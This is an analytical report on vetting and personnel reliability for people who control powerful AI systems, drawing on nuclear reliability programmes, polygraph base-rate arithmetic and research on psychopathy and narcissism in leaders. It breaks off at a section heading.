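# Vetting, two-person rules and personnel reliability for people who control powerful AI

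## Who commands powerful AI, and what screening can tell about them

Personnel security means deciding whom to trust with access to things that could do great harm, and finding out when that trust was a mistake. Governments apply it to intelligence officers and nuclear workers, and regulators apply versions of it to bankers and pilots. The same need now arises for the few people at AI developers and in governments who can direct, copy or alter highly capable AI systems. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model elsewhere, outside its developer's control.

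*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, lists two ways states already seek American AI technology: recruiting insiders, and remote-hiring schemes in which applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get IT jobs. Conventional background checks may not stop either.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by using, or intending to use, legitimate access in ways that could do harm. Other writers include anyone who has such access and could misuse it. This wider definition suits screening better, because nobody knows in advance who will betray the organisation. Martin formerly headed the British government body for protective security. He and Mercer write that, after decades of effort, human insider risk is still hard to understand and manage, many established practices have little empirical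 support, and practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of betrayal.

### Operators and principals

An operator is a staff member, such as an engineer with access to the model's weights, who has the technical access to run, change or copy a system but not final authority over its use. A principal is a person whose instructions the system is built or ordered to follow, such as a chief executive or a head of state. An operator who wants to misuse a system usually has to break a rule, by stealing something or getting around a control, while a principal may only have to give an order.

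Most security practice concerns operators. The US Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program certifies the people who perform duties with nuclear weapons and with the systems that command them (ClearanceJobs, 2025). It does not cover the president, who alone can order the weapons' use. The U.S. Code also exempts the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges from its rules on access to classified information. *Security Clearances and Presidential Authority* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Congressional Research Service as explaining that the Constitution sets the criteria for these offices, so only an amendment could add a clearance requirement. An executive order defines the clearance system, and the president can change its terms at will.

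*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to what AI companies should tell regulators, treats the insider threat as coming from employees and contractors with privileged access who might misuse, steal or tamper with internal models.

The reasons for this are practical as well as legal. Vetting depends on someone with authority over a post, who decides who is fit to hold it and can take it away. Only voters, a legislature or a board have that authority over a principal, and they choose on other grounds and seldom see an investigator's file. Inside a company, the security staff report indirectly to the person they would have to investigate.

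A senior insider also has means that a technician lacks. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams compared ten spies with seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites. In one of the seven cases, the director of a Russian radioisotope factory ordered his staff to falsify customs forms so that iridium-192 would pass as a different isotope. The staff complied under pressure, but customs officers, who were outside his command, noticed that the radiation readings did not match the paperwork.

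### Three ways a trusted person becomes dangerous

Some people are unfit when they arrive, because they have hostile intentions or a record or disposition that a competent inquiry would have found. Others are sound when they join, but someone later recruits or coerces them, or they volunteer their services after a grievance or a run of debt. In the remaining cases, the position itself gradually changes the person, who comes to want different things or to think more things permissible. This is value drift, and it involves no particular event that an investigator could date.

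According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders became active after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. Infiltration may be undercounted, though, because good infiltrators are among the people least likely to appear in the statistics. Camp and Williams found a similar pattern among the spies they studied. Most decided on their own to volunteer, and several did so after what they call a trigger event. The trigger was a divorce for Aldrich Ames and Jim Nicholson, both of the CIA, and a denied promotion for the Swedish officer Stig Wennerström. Three of the nuclear cases followed pay cuts when the Soviet Union collapsed.

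Camp and Williams also record faults in hiring practices in four of the ten spy cases, such as background investigations that missed past drug use, a criminal history or a falsified education. One man could fall into more than one group. Glenn Michael Souther was a US Navy photographer in Italy, with modest access, when the Soviet Union recruited him in 1980. Investigators interviewed his girlfriend in 1983, and she compared the conversation to a five-minute interview for a job at Kmart. Despite his conviction for sexual battery and loudly anti-American opinions, the Navy had moved him to a Top Secret facility by 1984.

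Slow change is the hardest of the three to find in such material. Camp and Williams used a form with a space for the recruitment or the decision to act, and a researcher who looks for a turning point tends to find one. Neither they nor Martin and Mercer measure how often holding power gradually changes someone who began in good faith.

### Four kinds of check

An organisation can select people before it trusts them, watch them afterwards, divide authority so that no one can act alone, and replace them after a time. The first two methods match the two stages of Martin and Mercer's model, which are "pre-trust" measures such as vetting and "in-trust" measures such as monitoring. Governance and culture support both stages.

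Selection can screen out people who are already unfit when they apply. It can also slightly reduce the risk that a foreign intelligence service will later recruit someone, by rejecting applicants whose debts or ties would give it leverage over them. But it can predict almost nothing about how ten years in the post will change a person.

Monitoring people after screening can help catch later recruitment and coercion, because a spy with a handler has meetings, money and odd working hours to hide. It reveals much less when the harmful act looks like part of the job. Camp and Williams found that most of the insiders they studied used their normal, everyday access, and concluded that tracking anomalies is probably not enough. Value drift is even harder to notice, because colleagues who see a person daily adjust to each small change and may be changing in the same way themselves.

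Unlike screening, dividing authority between two people doesn't require judging anyone's character. It can stop a bad recruit, a blackmailed engineer or a director who has changed over the years, as long as the second person is independent and willing to refuse. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at a Russian plant, stole small amounts of highly enriched uranium at a time while his colleagues were out of the room. A rule requiring two people to be present would have made that much harder.

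Replacing people is the check most directly suited to slow changes in them. It limits how long holding a position can affect someone, and how long a recruited insider stays useful. The drawback is that each successor has to go through selection and may prove unreliable.

*Risk Reporting* sorts the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity, and the four checks fit that scheme fairly well. Selecting and watching are mainly ways to learn about motive. Dividing authority removes opportunity, and replacement eventually does too. On motive, the guide says that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. This is partly because the agents are skilled and partly because of arithmetic that would apply even if they were clumsy.

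### What a failed test means

Any screen flags some people and passes the rest. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it passes. A harmless person it flags is a false positive. The base rate is the share of the whole group who are dangerous, and it does not depend on how good the screen is.

Employers want to know something else: given that the test has flagged this person, how likely is it that he or she is dangerous? Take a group of N people with base rate b, and a test with sensitivity s and specificity t. The group contains N × b dangerous people, of whom the test flags N × b × s. It contains N × (1 − b) harmless people, of whom the test flags N × (1 − b) × (1 − t). Divide the first number of flags by the total, and N cancels:

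share of flagged people who are dangerous = (b × s) / [(b × s) + (1 − b) × (1 − t)]

This is Bayes' rule. When b is tiny, 1 − b is nearly 1, so even a small rate of false alarms among harmless people produces far more false flags than correct ones.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) provides the standard illustration. It reviews the science of the "lie detector", which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The report works through a hypothetical case of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and gives results for two settings of the test. The first four rows below follow from its counts, and division gives the last two.

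| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail, of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail, of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 84.0% | 99.6% |
| Spies among those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 0.02% | 0.08% |

At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. At the strict setting, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. For the test to catch 80% of the spies and for spies to make up half of those who fail, it could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal staff.

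These figures rest on assumptions that favor the polygraph. They assume an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median in the laboratory data that the National Research Council reviewed was 0.86, and the committee expected real screening to be less accurate than laboratory tests about specific mock crimes. The National Academies (2002), the council's parent body, noted in a summary that the example also assumes no spy uses countermeasures, which are physical or mental techniques that can distort the readings.

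A failed polygraph is stronger evidence of guilt in a police investigation, where a larger share of examinees is likely to be guilty. The National Research Council calculated that if 5,000 of 10,000 examinees are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on where the threshold is set. Among the 10,000 employees, by contrast, between 95% and 99.5% of those who fail are innocent. Across the range that the committee examined, the base rate mattered more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold. A questionnaire, interview or monitoring program with the same accuracy would give the same results.

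Doctors face this problem when they screen for rare diseases, and they usually solve it by giving people who test positive a second, more accurate test. The committee found no such second test for spies. It therefore advised agencies that if they used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed one only as a reason to investigate further. Careers can still suffer while a case stays open. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

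Agencies mostly seem to have chosen a lenient threshold. Of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations that the Department of Defense reported, about 3% produced a significant response or substantive information. Passing at such a threshold means little. In the strict column of the table, a pass lowers the chance that a given employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,250. Yet the committee found that many officials believed a pass cleared a person, and it feared that this confidence would lead agencies to relax other precautions.

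In October 2006, the Department of Energy, whose laboratories had prompted the study, stopped using the polygraph as a general screen for applicants and staff, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007). The department estimated that this reduced the number of employees subject to the test from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. Random counterintelligence evaluations remained one of the grounds for testing.

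The calculation is less certain for principals because nobody knows how common value drift is among people with great power. It may not be as rare as spying. If it affected one in five, a test with the sensitive setting's error rates would be correct for 56% of the people it flagged. Such a test would be hard to find, because a polygraph examiner looks for signs of lying, and a person whose idea of what is permissible has shifted gradually may answer every question truthfully. Errors also do more harm when the person screened is a principal. By the committee's reasoning, a suspicious threshold makes most sense where a missed threat could do the most damage, as it could with a principal, but a false alarm also does the most harm where the person is hardest to replace.

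### Why success is hard to show

Serious betrayals are so rare that it is hard to judge whether a programme works, just as it is hard to interpret a single test. Suppose that, without a programme, one employee in 10,000 commits a serious betrayal each year. An organisation of 1,000 people would then expect one betrayal a decade, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If a programme halved the rate, that chance would rise to 61%, so ten years without a betrayal would be weak evidence that the programme works. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, the organisation would need some 200 years of records, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

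The National Research Council's committee observed that the actual base rate in screening, here the share of staff who would betray the organisation, is never known and can only be roughly bounded. Undetected insiders make the count too low, and Martin and Mercer warn that organisations then take the lack of known cases as evidence that there are none. The plant from which Smirnov stole uranium had not noticed that any was missing, and police arrested him in a chance encounter over stolen batteries. Nobody has identified the person who sabotaged the Doel 4 nuclear power plant in Belgium. Better monitoring can make a programme look worse by uncovering betrayals that would once have gone undetected.

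The committee thought polygraph screening probably discourages some would-be spies and draws admissions from others, more because people believe in the machine than because it is accurate. A programme could work this way without ever catching anyone. But the committee found surprisingly little scientific evidence on what produces deterrence, and asked for research on it.

The remaining evidence comes from case studies, which have their own bias. Camp and Williams chose their ten spies, with advice from counterintelligence professionals, to show a range of lessons, and took their seven nuclear cases from an existing collection. These cases can show how betrayals happen and which safeguards were missing, but not how many divorced or disappointed employees never betrayed anyone. Without that number, a trigger event such as a divorce has the same base-rate problem as a failed polygraph, because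 most of the people it flags may be innocent. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy" and ask for observational studies and experiments to identify the variables that matter. Such studies are feasible for operators, who number in the thousands, but there are too few principals for a statistical study of any design.

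## How nuclear personnel reliability programmes certify and remove people

The US armed forces recorded how many people they removed from nuclear weapons duty each year from 1975 to 1990. Those counts and a detailed public manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended for the fourth time in 2022), show how the Personnel Reliability Program works and how much can be learned from its results.

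### Getting certified

An Air Force technician who maintains nuclear missiles has both access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them, so she holds a "critical" position, as do pilots, missile crews and people who handle launch messages. Crane operators and most guards have access without the knowledge, and hold "controlled" positions. Cooks and clerks need no certification. Units must keep certified positions to the minimum the mission requires and review the list every year.

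A certifying official decides whether to accept a candidate. The official confirms that she is eligible for a Top Secret clearance, with an investigation completed in the last five years (a controlled position requires only Secret), and reads her personnel file and any local information about her conduct. Medical staff screen her health records. A doctor examines her only if those records are inadequate, and adds a mental health consultation only if something suggests she needs one. She is also subject to drug testing and must show that she can learn the technical work. The official then interviews her in person and explains that she must report problems in herself and her colleagues.

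The standards include dependability, emotional stability, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The official applies them by looking at nine kinds of evidence: personal conduct, mental disorders, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment or assault, security violations and misuse of computers. For each, the manual lists facts that should cause concern and facts that may excuse them. Debt matters less, for example, if it came from losing a job. The Department of Defense has no scoring system and asks instead for "an overall common sense judgment". The official can therefore take account of circumstances, but two officials could reach different decisions about the same person.

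If a person's background investigation is unfinished, the certifying official can grant her interim certification. Guards see her interim status on the entry list, and she cannot form a two-person team with anyone else who has interim certification.

### Observation, suspension and appeal

Officials observe a certified person for as long as she holds the job. The certifying official must check her behaviour and performance often, and gather what supervisors and colleagues notice. She agrees to let officials see medical, police, employment and credit records about her life on and off duty. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and staff in designated command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests. If someone works out of sight, the official must write a plan to make up for the missing observation, with measures such as extra interviews, drug tests or credit checks.

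When a doubt arises, the official can suspend her for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Suspected suicidal behaviour always leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. Suspension gives the official time to investigate without starting decertification, which goes on her permanent record.

To decertify someone, the certifying official must give them written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior reviewing official then has 15 working days to decide whether to approve the decertification. Decertification is mandatory for some findings, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. These findings also include the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person, so a commander's doubts can be enough to remove someone.

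A decertified person's right to contest the decision depends on which service they belong to. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy allow a written rebuttal, and the Navy also allows an appeal against the reviewing official's decision. The Air Force allows only a request that a higher authority reconsider. To return, the person needs approval from the head of their military department or agency, who must be satisfied that the reason for removal no longer applies. Someone who lost certification because of an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare.

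The scheme's requirements are looser for people higher in the chain of command. A reviewing official must certify the certifying official, but does not need to be certified unless other nuclear duties require it. The person who supervises the process in a unit may therefore never have gone through it, and the president, at the top of the chain, is not covered at all.

### Energy Department staff and civilian reactor workers

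The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with the most closely guarded category of weapons-usable material. Before adding a position to the programme, a manager must consider whether a physical barrier or a change in procedure would make certification unnecessary, and must use that alternative if it is practicable.

Under the rule as of July 2026, certification lasts at most a year. Each renewal requires reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, management and security staff. A candidate completes a psychological test and an interview with a psychologist, who can vary the questions based on the answers. Employees repeat the interview every year and the test every third year. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and see a doctor or psychologist before returning from five or more days of sick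 leave.

The Defense Department's programme has no equivalent routine psychological test. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford University physician who studied the programme in the 1980s, wanted one, along with a medical examination for every candidate and an interview about emotional stability. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), he listed these among reforms the military had not adopted, and the current manual still does not require any of them for everyone.

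Energy Department employees have stronger formal rights when they lose certification. Temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut their pay. If the site manager revokes an employee's certification, the employee has 20 working days to request reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. The employee can have a lawyer at the hearing, where witnesses testify under oath and can be cross-examined. Either side can then appeal to an under secretary. But the employee must prove that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge ignores any recovery since the decision and resolves remaining doubts against the employee, so the rules favour removal, like the suspicious threshold in the polygraph example.

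The companies that run civilian reactors do the vetting, under section 73.56 of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the commission's proposal to change those rules, describes the current duties. Companies verify identity, check criminal and credit history, carry out psychological assessments and teach staff to notice and report troubling behaviour. Each year, supervisors review everyone who has unescorted access.

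### What the removal figures show

In 1975 the Personnel Reliability Program covered 119,625 people, and the services decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978 and was still 4.9% in 1983. It fell to 2.6% by 1986 and was 2.9% in 1990, when the services decertified 1,900 of 66,510 people. The annual figures that Abrams collected from the Defense Department add up to 66,133 decertifications from 1975 to 1990. Drug abuse was the most common reason.

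| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15.3% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

The decertification rate may have fallen because initial screening improved, commanders became less strict or fewer people misbehaved. Abrams thought the main cause was the military's introduction of drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. Survey data supports his explanation, as the share of military personnel who reported recent drug use fell from 27% in 1980 to about 14% in 1985. But the decertification rate barely moved for two years after the policy began, possibly because testing at first caught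 more users while it discouraged others. The figures are better evidence about drug use than about disloyalty, because none of the six headings covers spying, sabotage or theft.

Abrams also drew the stronger conclusion that, on average, at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. The removals don't support that number, because they are a yearly total, and the number serving on a given day also depends on how long each problem went unnoticed. With 1,900 removals a year, about 950 such people would be serving at a time if problems went unnoticed for six months on average, and 3,800 if they went unnoticed for two years. These figures leave out people who were never caught, but they also include people removed for poor attitude or negligence, some of whom were probably not unstable.

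*The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports an exchange with the same ambiguity. Abrams argued that some 5,000 removals a year implied thousands of similar people still on duty, and a Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with its programme. The number of removals could not settle the matter, because a programme that catches nearly everyone it should can remove the same number of people as one that catches half, if the second has twice as many to find.

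The services must still report certifications and removals to the Defense Department every year. Abrams's series is too old to provide much evidence about the present force.

### When colleagues keep quiet

Cases at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State suggest some of what the counts left out. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men who had been through certification and had ties to the base committed acts of extreme violence. Three of them killed seven people in all, and two of the four killed themselves. According to Abrams, recent reviews had found nothing that might have led any of them to lose his certification.

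Two of the four had shown warning signs. Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine who shot himself in a guard tower, had talked for weeks about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old member of a submarine crew that could launch nuclear missiles, killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk. The Navy later found that people knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors. In a third case, Tommy Metcalf suffocated an elderly couple, and the Navy reportedly found no fault with the screening.

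None of the men misused a nuclear weapon, and four cases at one base are not enough to estimate a failure rate. But the cases do show that observation by colleagues depends on the colleagues reporting what they see. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten 2019), a study of insider risks to nuclear command systems, calls unwillingness to report co-workers a major obstacle. Colleagues may not want to end a friend's career over something that could be harmless, and they may be taking part in the misconduct themselves, as Air Force missile officers were when they cheated together on proficiency tests.

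### Bruce Ivins and motives that look like dedication

The best-known failure outside weapons work involved Bruce Ivins, a civilian scientist and leading anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. Investigators believe that he mailed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made at least 17 others ill. He had legitimate access to anthrax and knew how to handle it.

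Schouten writes that Ivins also committed safety violations, probably because his mental and physical health was deteriorating, and that he eventually lost access to the anthrax laboratory because of them. Reliability programmes look for this sort of evidence. But carelessness in a laboratory does not show that someone might use anthrax to attack people, and a supervisor could reasonably have treated the violations as only a safety problem.

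Nobody has established his motive. Schouten suggests he may have wanted to restore his standing at the institute, impress colleagues, draw attention to the threat of biological attack, or profit from a vaccine patent he partly owned. A reviewer using the Defense Department's nine headings might have asked about his financial interest in the patent. The other motives would have been much harder to recognise, because a scientist who wants recognition and thinks the public underestimates a danger looks dedicated.

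Value drift presents the same difficulty. The Energy Department tells supervisors to report "significant behavioral changes", but it lists these beside moodiness, depression and loss of emotional control. It defines reliability as "an individual's ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". Someone who stays sober, solvent and calm could come to accept acts that once seemed wrong, and still meet that definition every year until they acted. The Defense Department's requirement of a positive attitude may even be counterproductive, since it would expose someone who had come to doubt the mission more readily than someone who had become too zealous.

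### The cost of admitting illness

Employees in the Energy Department's programme must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. Employees who see a psychiatrist therefore have to tell their employer, but they would leave much less evidence of a problem if they avoided treatment. Medical reviewers in the Defense Department's programme can also miss untreated problems, because health records mostly describe problems for which someone sought help. Airline pilots also have reason to conceal illness, because their licences depend on their health.

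Both departments have tried to make it less risky for people to report their own problems. The Department of Energy protects pay during temporary removal and allows people to return after successful treatment for addiction. The Department of Defense lets certifying officials excuse a period of instability that followed a death or divorce and has since passed. It also allows victims of sexual assault to report confidentially, so a doctor can tell the certifying official that a person needs to be suspended without revealing why. These provisions make it safer to admit a problem that requires a short absence. They do less for someone with a lasting illness, who may still lose the job permanently.

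Nobody knows how many people hide an illness for this reason. The number cannot be worked out from removal figures, because a rise in medical removals might mean that more people were ill or that more of them trusted the system enough to report their illness.

### Old and subjective warning signs

Other warning signs, such as debt and sudden wealth, may have become less useful after the 1980s as the reasons for betrayal changed. Schouten reports a study of American spies by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Money was the only motive for 47% of the 1947–1979 group and 74% of the 1980s group, but only 7% of those between 1990 and 2007. In that last group, 57% spied because of divided loyalties.

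Credit checks can still be useful. Financial problems made some people vulnerable to recruitment, and money matters more in crimes other than espionage. A 1990 report for the Energy Department, which Schouten also describes, examined 62 insider crimes in other industries and found a financial motive among 68% of lone offenders and 92% of insiders who conspired with each other. A credit check may therefore be more useful against the theft of nuclear material than against espionage.

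Bias is harder to assess. "Poor attitude" accounted for about 15% of the removals between 1975 and 1990, and a supervisor's judgement of attitude can easily reflect dislike or prejudice. By 1991 certifying officials could also disqualify someone for aberrant behaviour without a doctor's agreement. The current manual forbids them to count sexual orientation against anyone. The annual reports it requires divide removals by service and type of employment, so they would not show whether officials doubt some groups more readily than others. The Soviet Union openly selected by ethnicity. Abrams writes that Russians made up barely half the population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts.

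### Lighter oversight of reactors in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its reactor security rules and reduce "unnecessary burdens". The order has affected civilian plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is retiring eight of its 11 security inspection procedures, including those for access authorisation and fitness for duty, and moving their most important parts into two new procedures, according to the Nuclear News report *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Annual baseline inspection time would fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41% to 48%. The commission says that inspectors will still examine samples of fitness-for-duty work in depth, and that plants must continue to meet its requirements.

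In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further and proposed relaxing the requirements themselves. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. Companies would no longer repeat credit checks on existing staff, which the commission considers less useful than criminal record updates and observation at work. Most employees would face fewer random drug tests. Companies would audit their own access programmes every three years instead of every two, and their contractors' programmes every two years instead of every year. If a company enrolled its staff in an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests, it could check criminal records less often.

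A company could stop psychological assessments at a plant if it showed that no achievable act of sabotage against the plant's equipment could cause a serious radiological release, even if staff and guards did nothing to prevent it. Relaxing vetting at such a plant is reasonable because a disturbed or disloyal employee could do less damage there.

The case for dropping some annual supervisor reviews is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would waive the review when a supervisor sees an employee often enough to form an informed opinion, reasoning that a formal review would then repeat what the supervisor already knows. Frequent contact may be enough to catch drunkenness or a sudden crisis, but it is less likely to catch slow change, which people tend to miss in someone they see every day. An annual review at least prompts the supervisor to compare the employee now with the same employee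 a year earlier.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole package, most of which is unrelated to vetting, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In July 2026 it extended the public comment period (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026).

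## Testing candidates for psychopathy, narcissism and related traits

Nuclear reliability programmes screen mainly for illness, drug use and misconduct. A candidate could pass all of these checks and still care nothing for other people. Psychologists call dispositions like this dark traits and try to measure them directly.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes testing people for four of these traits before they gain great power. Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness, impulsiveness, a lack of guilt and antisocial behaviour. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a constant need for admiration. Machiavellianism means manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

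People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. All four traits are matters of degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment, but very few would enjoy watching torture. No natural boundary separates a safe score from a dangerous one, so whoever runs the test has to choose a cut-off.

### How psychologists measure the traits

The standard tool for assessing psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An examiner interviews the person, reads their case history and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as pathological lying, lack of remorse and impulsivity. Researchers commonly use 30 points out of 40 as the threshold for psychopathy. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) calls the checklist's reliability in research "very high", but its source is Hare's own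 manual.

The case history is the main protection against faking, because the examiner can compare it with what the person says. Prisons and courts keep long records on offenders, but an executive's file may contain little more than a CV, references and some favourable appraisals.

Questionnaires are cheaper and much easier to fake, since they need only the candidate's own answers. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) describes the most widely used one for narcissism, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, which offers pairs of statements such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". Anyone applying for a position of trust can guess which answer sounds better. The Hogan Development Survey makes guessing harder by hiding its 14 narcissism items in a longer personality test. Even so, a careful candidate might avoid agreeing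 with "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again." Consistent scores don't rule out faking either, because a candidate can fake the answers the same way each time.

Ratings by colleagues are harder for a candidate to control. In a 360-degree assessment, superiors, peers and subordinates rate a person anonymously. Karen Landay, who studies psychopathy in leaders, recommended this method in Medical Xpress (2018) because quarterly results show little about how a manager treats people. But Althaus and Baumann point out that a manipulative person may have charmed their colleagues or could bribe them to lie. *Psychopathic leaders use surface acting to gain trust* (Dolan 2024) reports on a study of how such leaders influence their followers' opinions of them, partly by faking emotions.

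How long raters have known a person affects their ratings. Grijalva and colleagues describe an experiment in which leaderless groups met over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. In another study, experts with at least 20 hours of training watched managers in a single group discussion and still tended to pick out the narcissists as leaders. A one-day assessment may therefore favour the people it is meant to exclude, and former colleagues are probably better informants than new ones.

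Psychologists have also written instruments for the workplace, where Hare's items about juvenile delinquency and revoked parole are little use. Babiak and Hare developed one, the B-Scan. *Problem personalities in the workplace* describes another, the Corporate Personality Inventory, and notes that very few studies have tested the popular idea that psychopathic traits give people an advantage in business.

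Some chief executives will not take any test. Researchers have tried to estimate their narcissism from public evidence, such as how prominent their photograph is in the annual report or how much more they earn than the next-best-paid executive. This method doesn't need the executive's cooperation, but an executive who knew about it could manipulate the result, for example by asking for a smaller photograph.

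### The 203 managers

The best-known study of psychopathy in business is by Babiak and colleagues. Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven companies, used Hare's checklist to score 203 managers and other professionals whom the companies had chosen for management development. He drew on interviews, personnel records, observation at work and conversations with their colleagues. He left out two items about criminal history and scaled up the rest. The companies agreed that nobody on their staff would learn exactly what the research was about, so the managers, unlike candidates in a real screening programme, had no particular reason to hide psychopathic traits.

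About 80% of the managers scored between 0 and 3. Eight of them, or 3.9%, reached the threshold of 30. To compare the managers with the general public, the researchers converted their scores to those of a shorter version of the checklist. On that scale, 5.9% of the managers had scores suggesting possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of a community sample. The average manager, however, scored slightly lower than the average member of the public.

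The correlations below are between the psychopathy score and the companies' own ratings, which were available for 130 to 140 of the managers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Company's rating of the manager | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
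| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

High scorers made a good impression but did poor work. Their companies already had this information in their reviews, and still considered some of them future leaders. Acting on those reviews might have helped the companies more than buying a psychopathy test.

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, says the evidence that psychopathy is more common in business is tentative, and that this study is perhaps the clearest support for it. The correlation between score and rank was 0.02, which does not support the magazine's claim that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. Seven of the nine people who scored at least 25 were managers (78%), the same share as in the whole sample.

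The 3.9% estimate is rough. The 203 managers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly lie between 2% and 8%. Babiak alone scored them, and he interviewed some of their bosses and subordinates. The same opinions may therefore have influenced both his scores and the company ratings, which would inflate the correlations.

### Dark traits and leadership

Larger reviews have found weaker relationships. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 independent samples. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They were moderately less likely to practise transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. Women with them were not, and those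 who did lead were rated less effective. The researchers concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown".

Landay and Harms nevertheless wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that it is a real concern that selection fails to screen out psychopathic tendencies, at least in men. The two positions are compatible, because an average across ordinary managers can show that psychopathic traits make little difference to most careers but reveals very little about the rare person with an extreme score and enormous power.

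The findings on narcissism are similar. Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders because they tend to be extraverted. They rated themselves as more effective leaders, but other people did not. Moderately narcissistic leaders seemed to be the most effective. Landay and Harms suggest the same may be true of psychopathic traits, because boldness helps a leader make hard decisions. *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace* (Smith, 2013) also separates boldness from the more harmful parts of psychopathy. A screen that rejected everyone with an above-average score could therefore exclude some good leaders.

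Machiavellianism may not help people become leaders. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) found that leaders were less Machiavellian than other people. When the study accounted for the overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who led.

### What a positive result would mean

Suppose a test flags 80% of people who have a dangerous level of a trait and passes 90% of those who don't. If 1% of 1,000 candidates have the trait, the test flags eight of those ten people and 99 others, so about 7% of the people it flags have the trait. If 4% have it, which is close to Babiak's figure for managers, the test flags 32 of those 40 people and 96 others, so 25% of the people it flags have the trait.

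A test like this would be more useful than a polygraph screen for spies, because the trait is much more common than spying. A company with plenty of good candidates might be willing to reject three suitable people for every dangerous one. It could also give a second test to everyone who failed the first. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 73% of the people who failed both would have the trait, but only 64% of people with the trait would fail both. The errors would probably be related, though, because someone who can charm an interviewer may also have charmed the colleagues who rate them.

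### Althaus and Baumann's proposal

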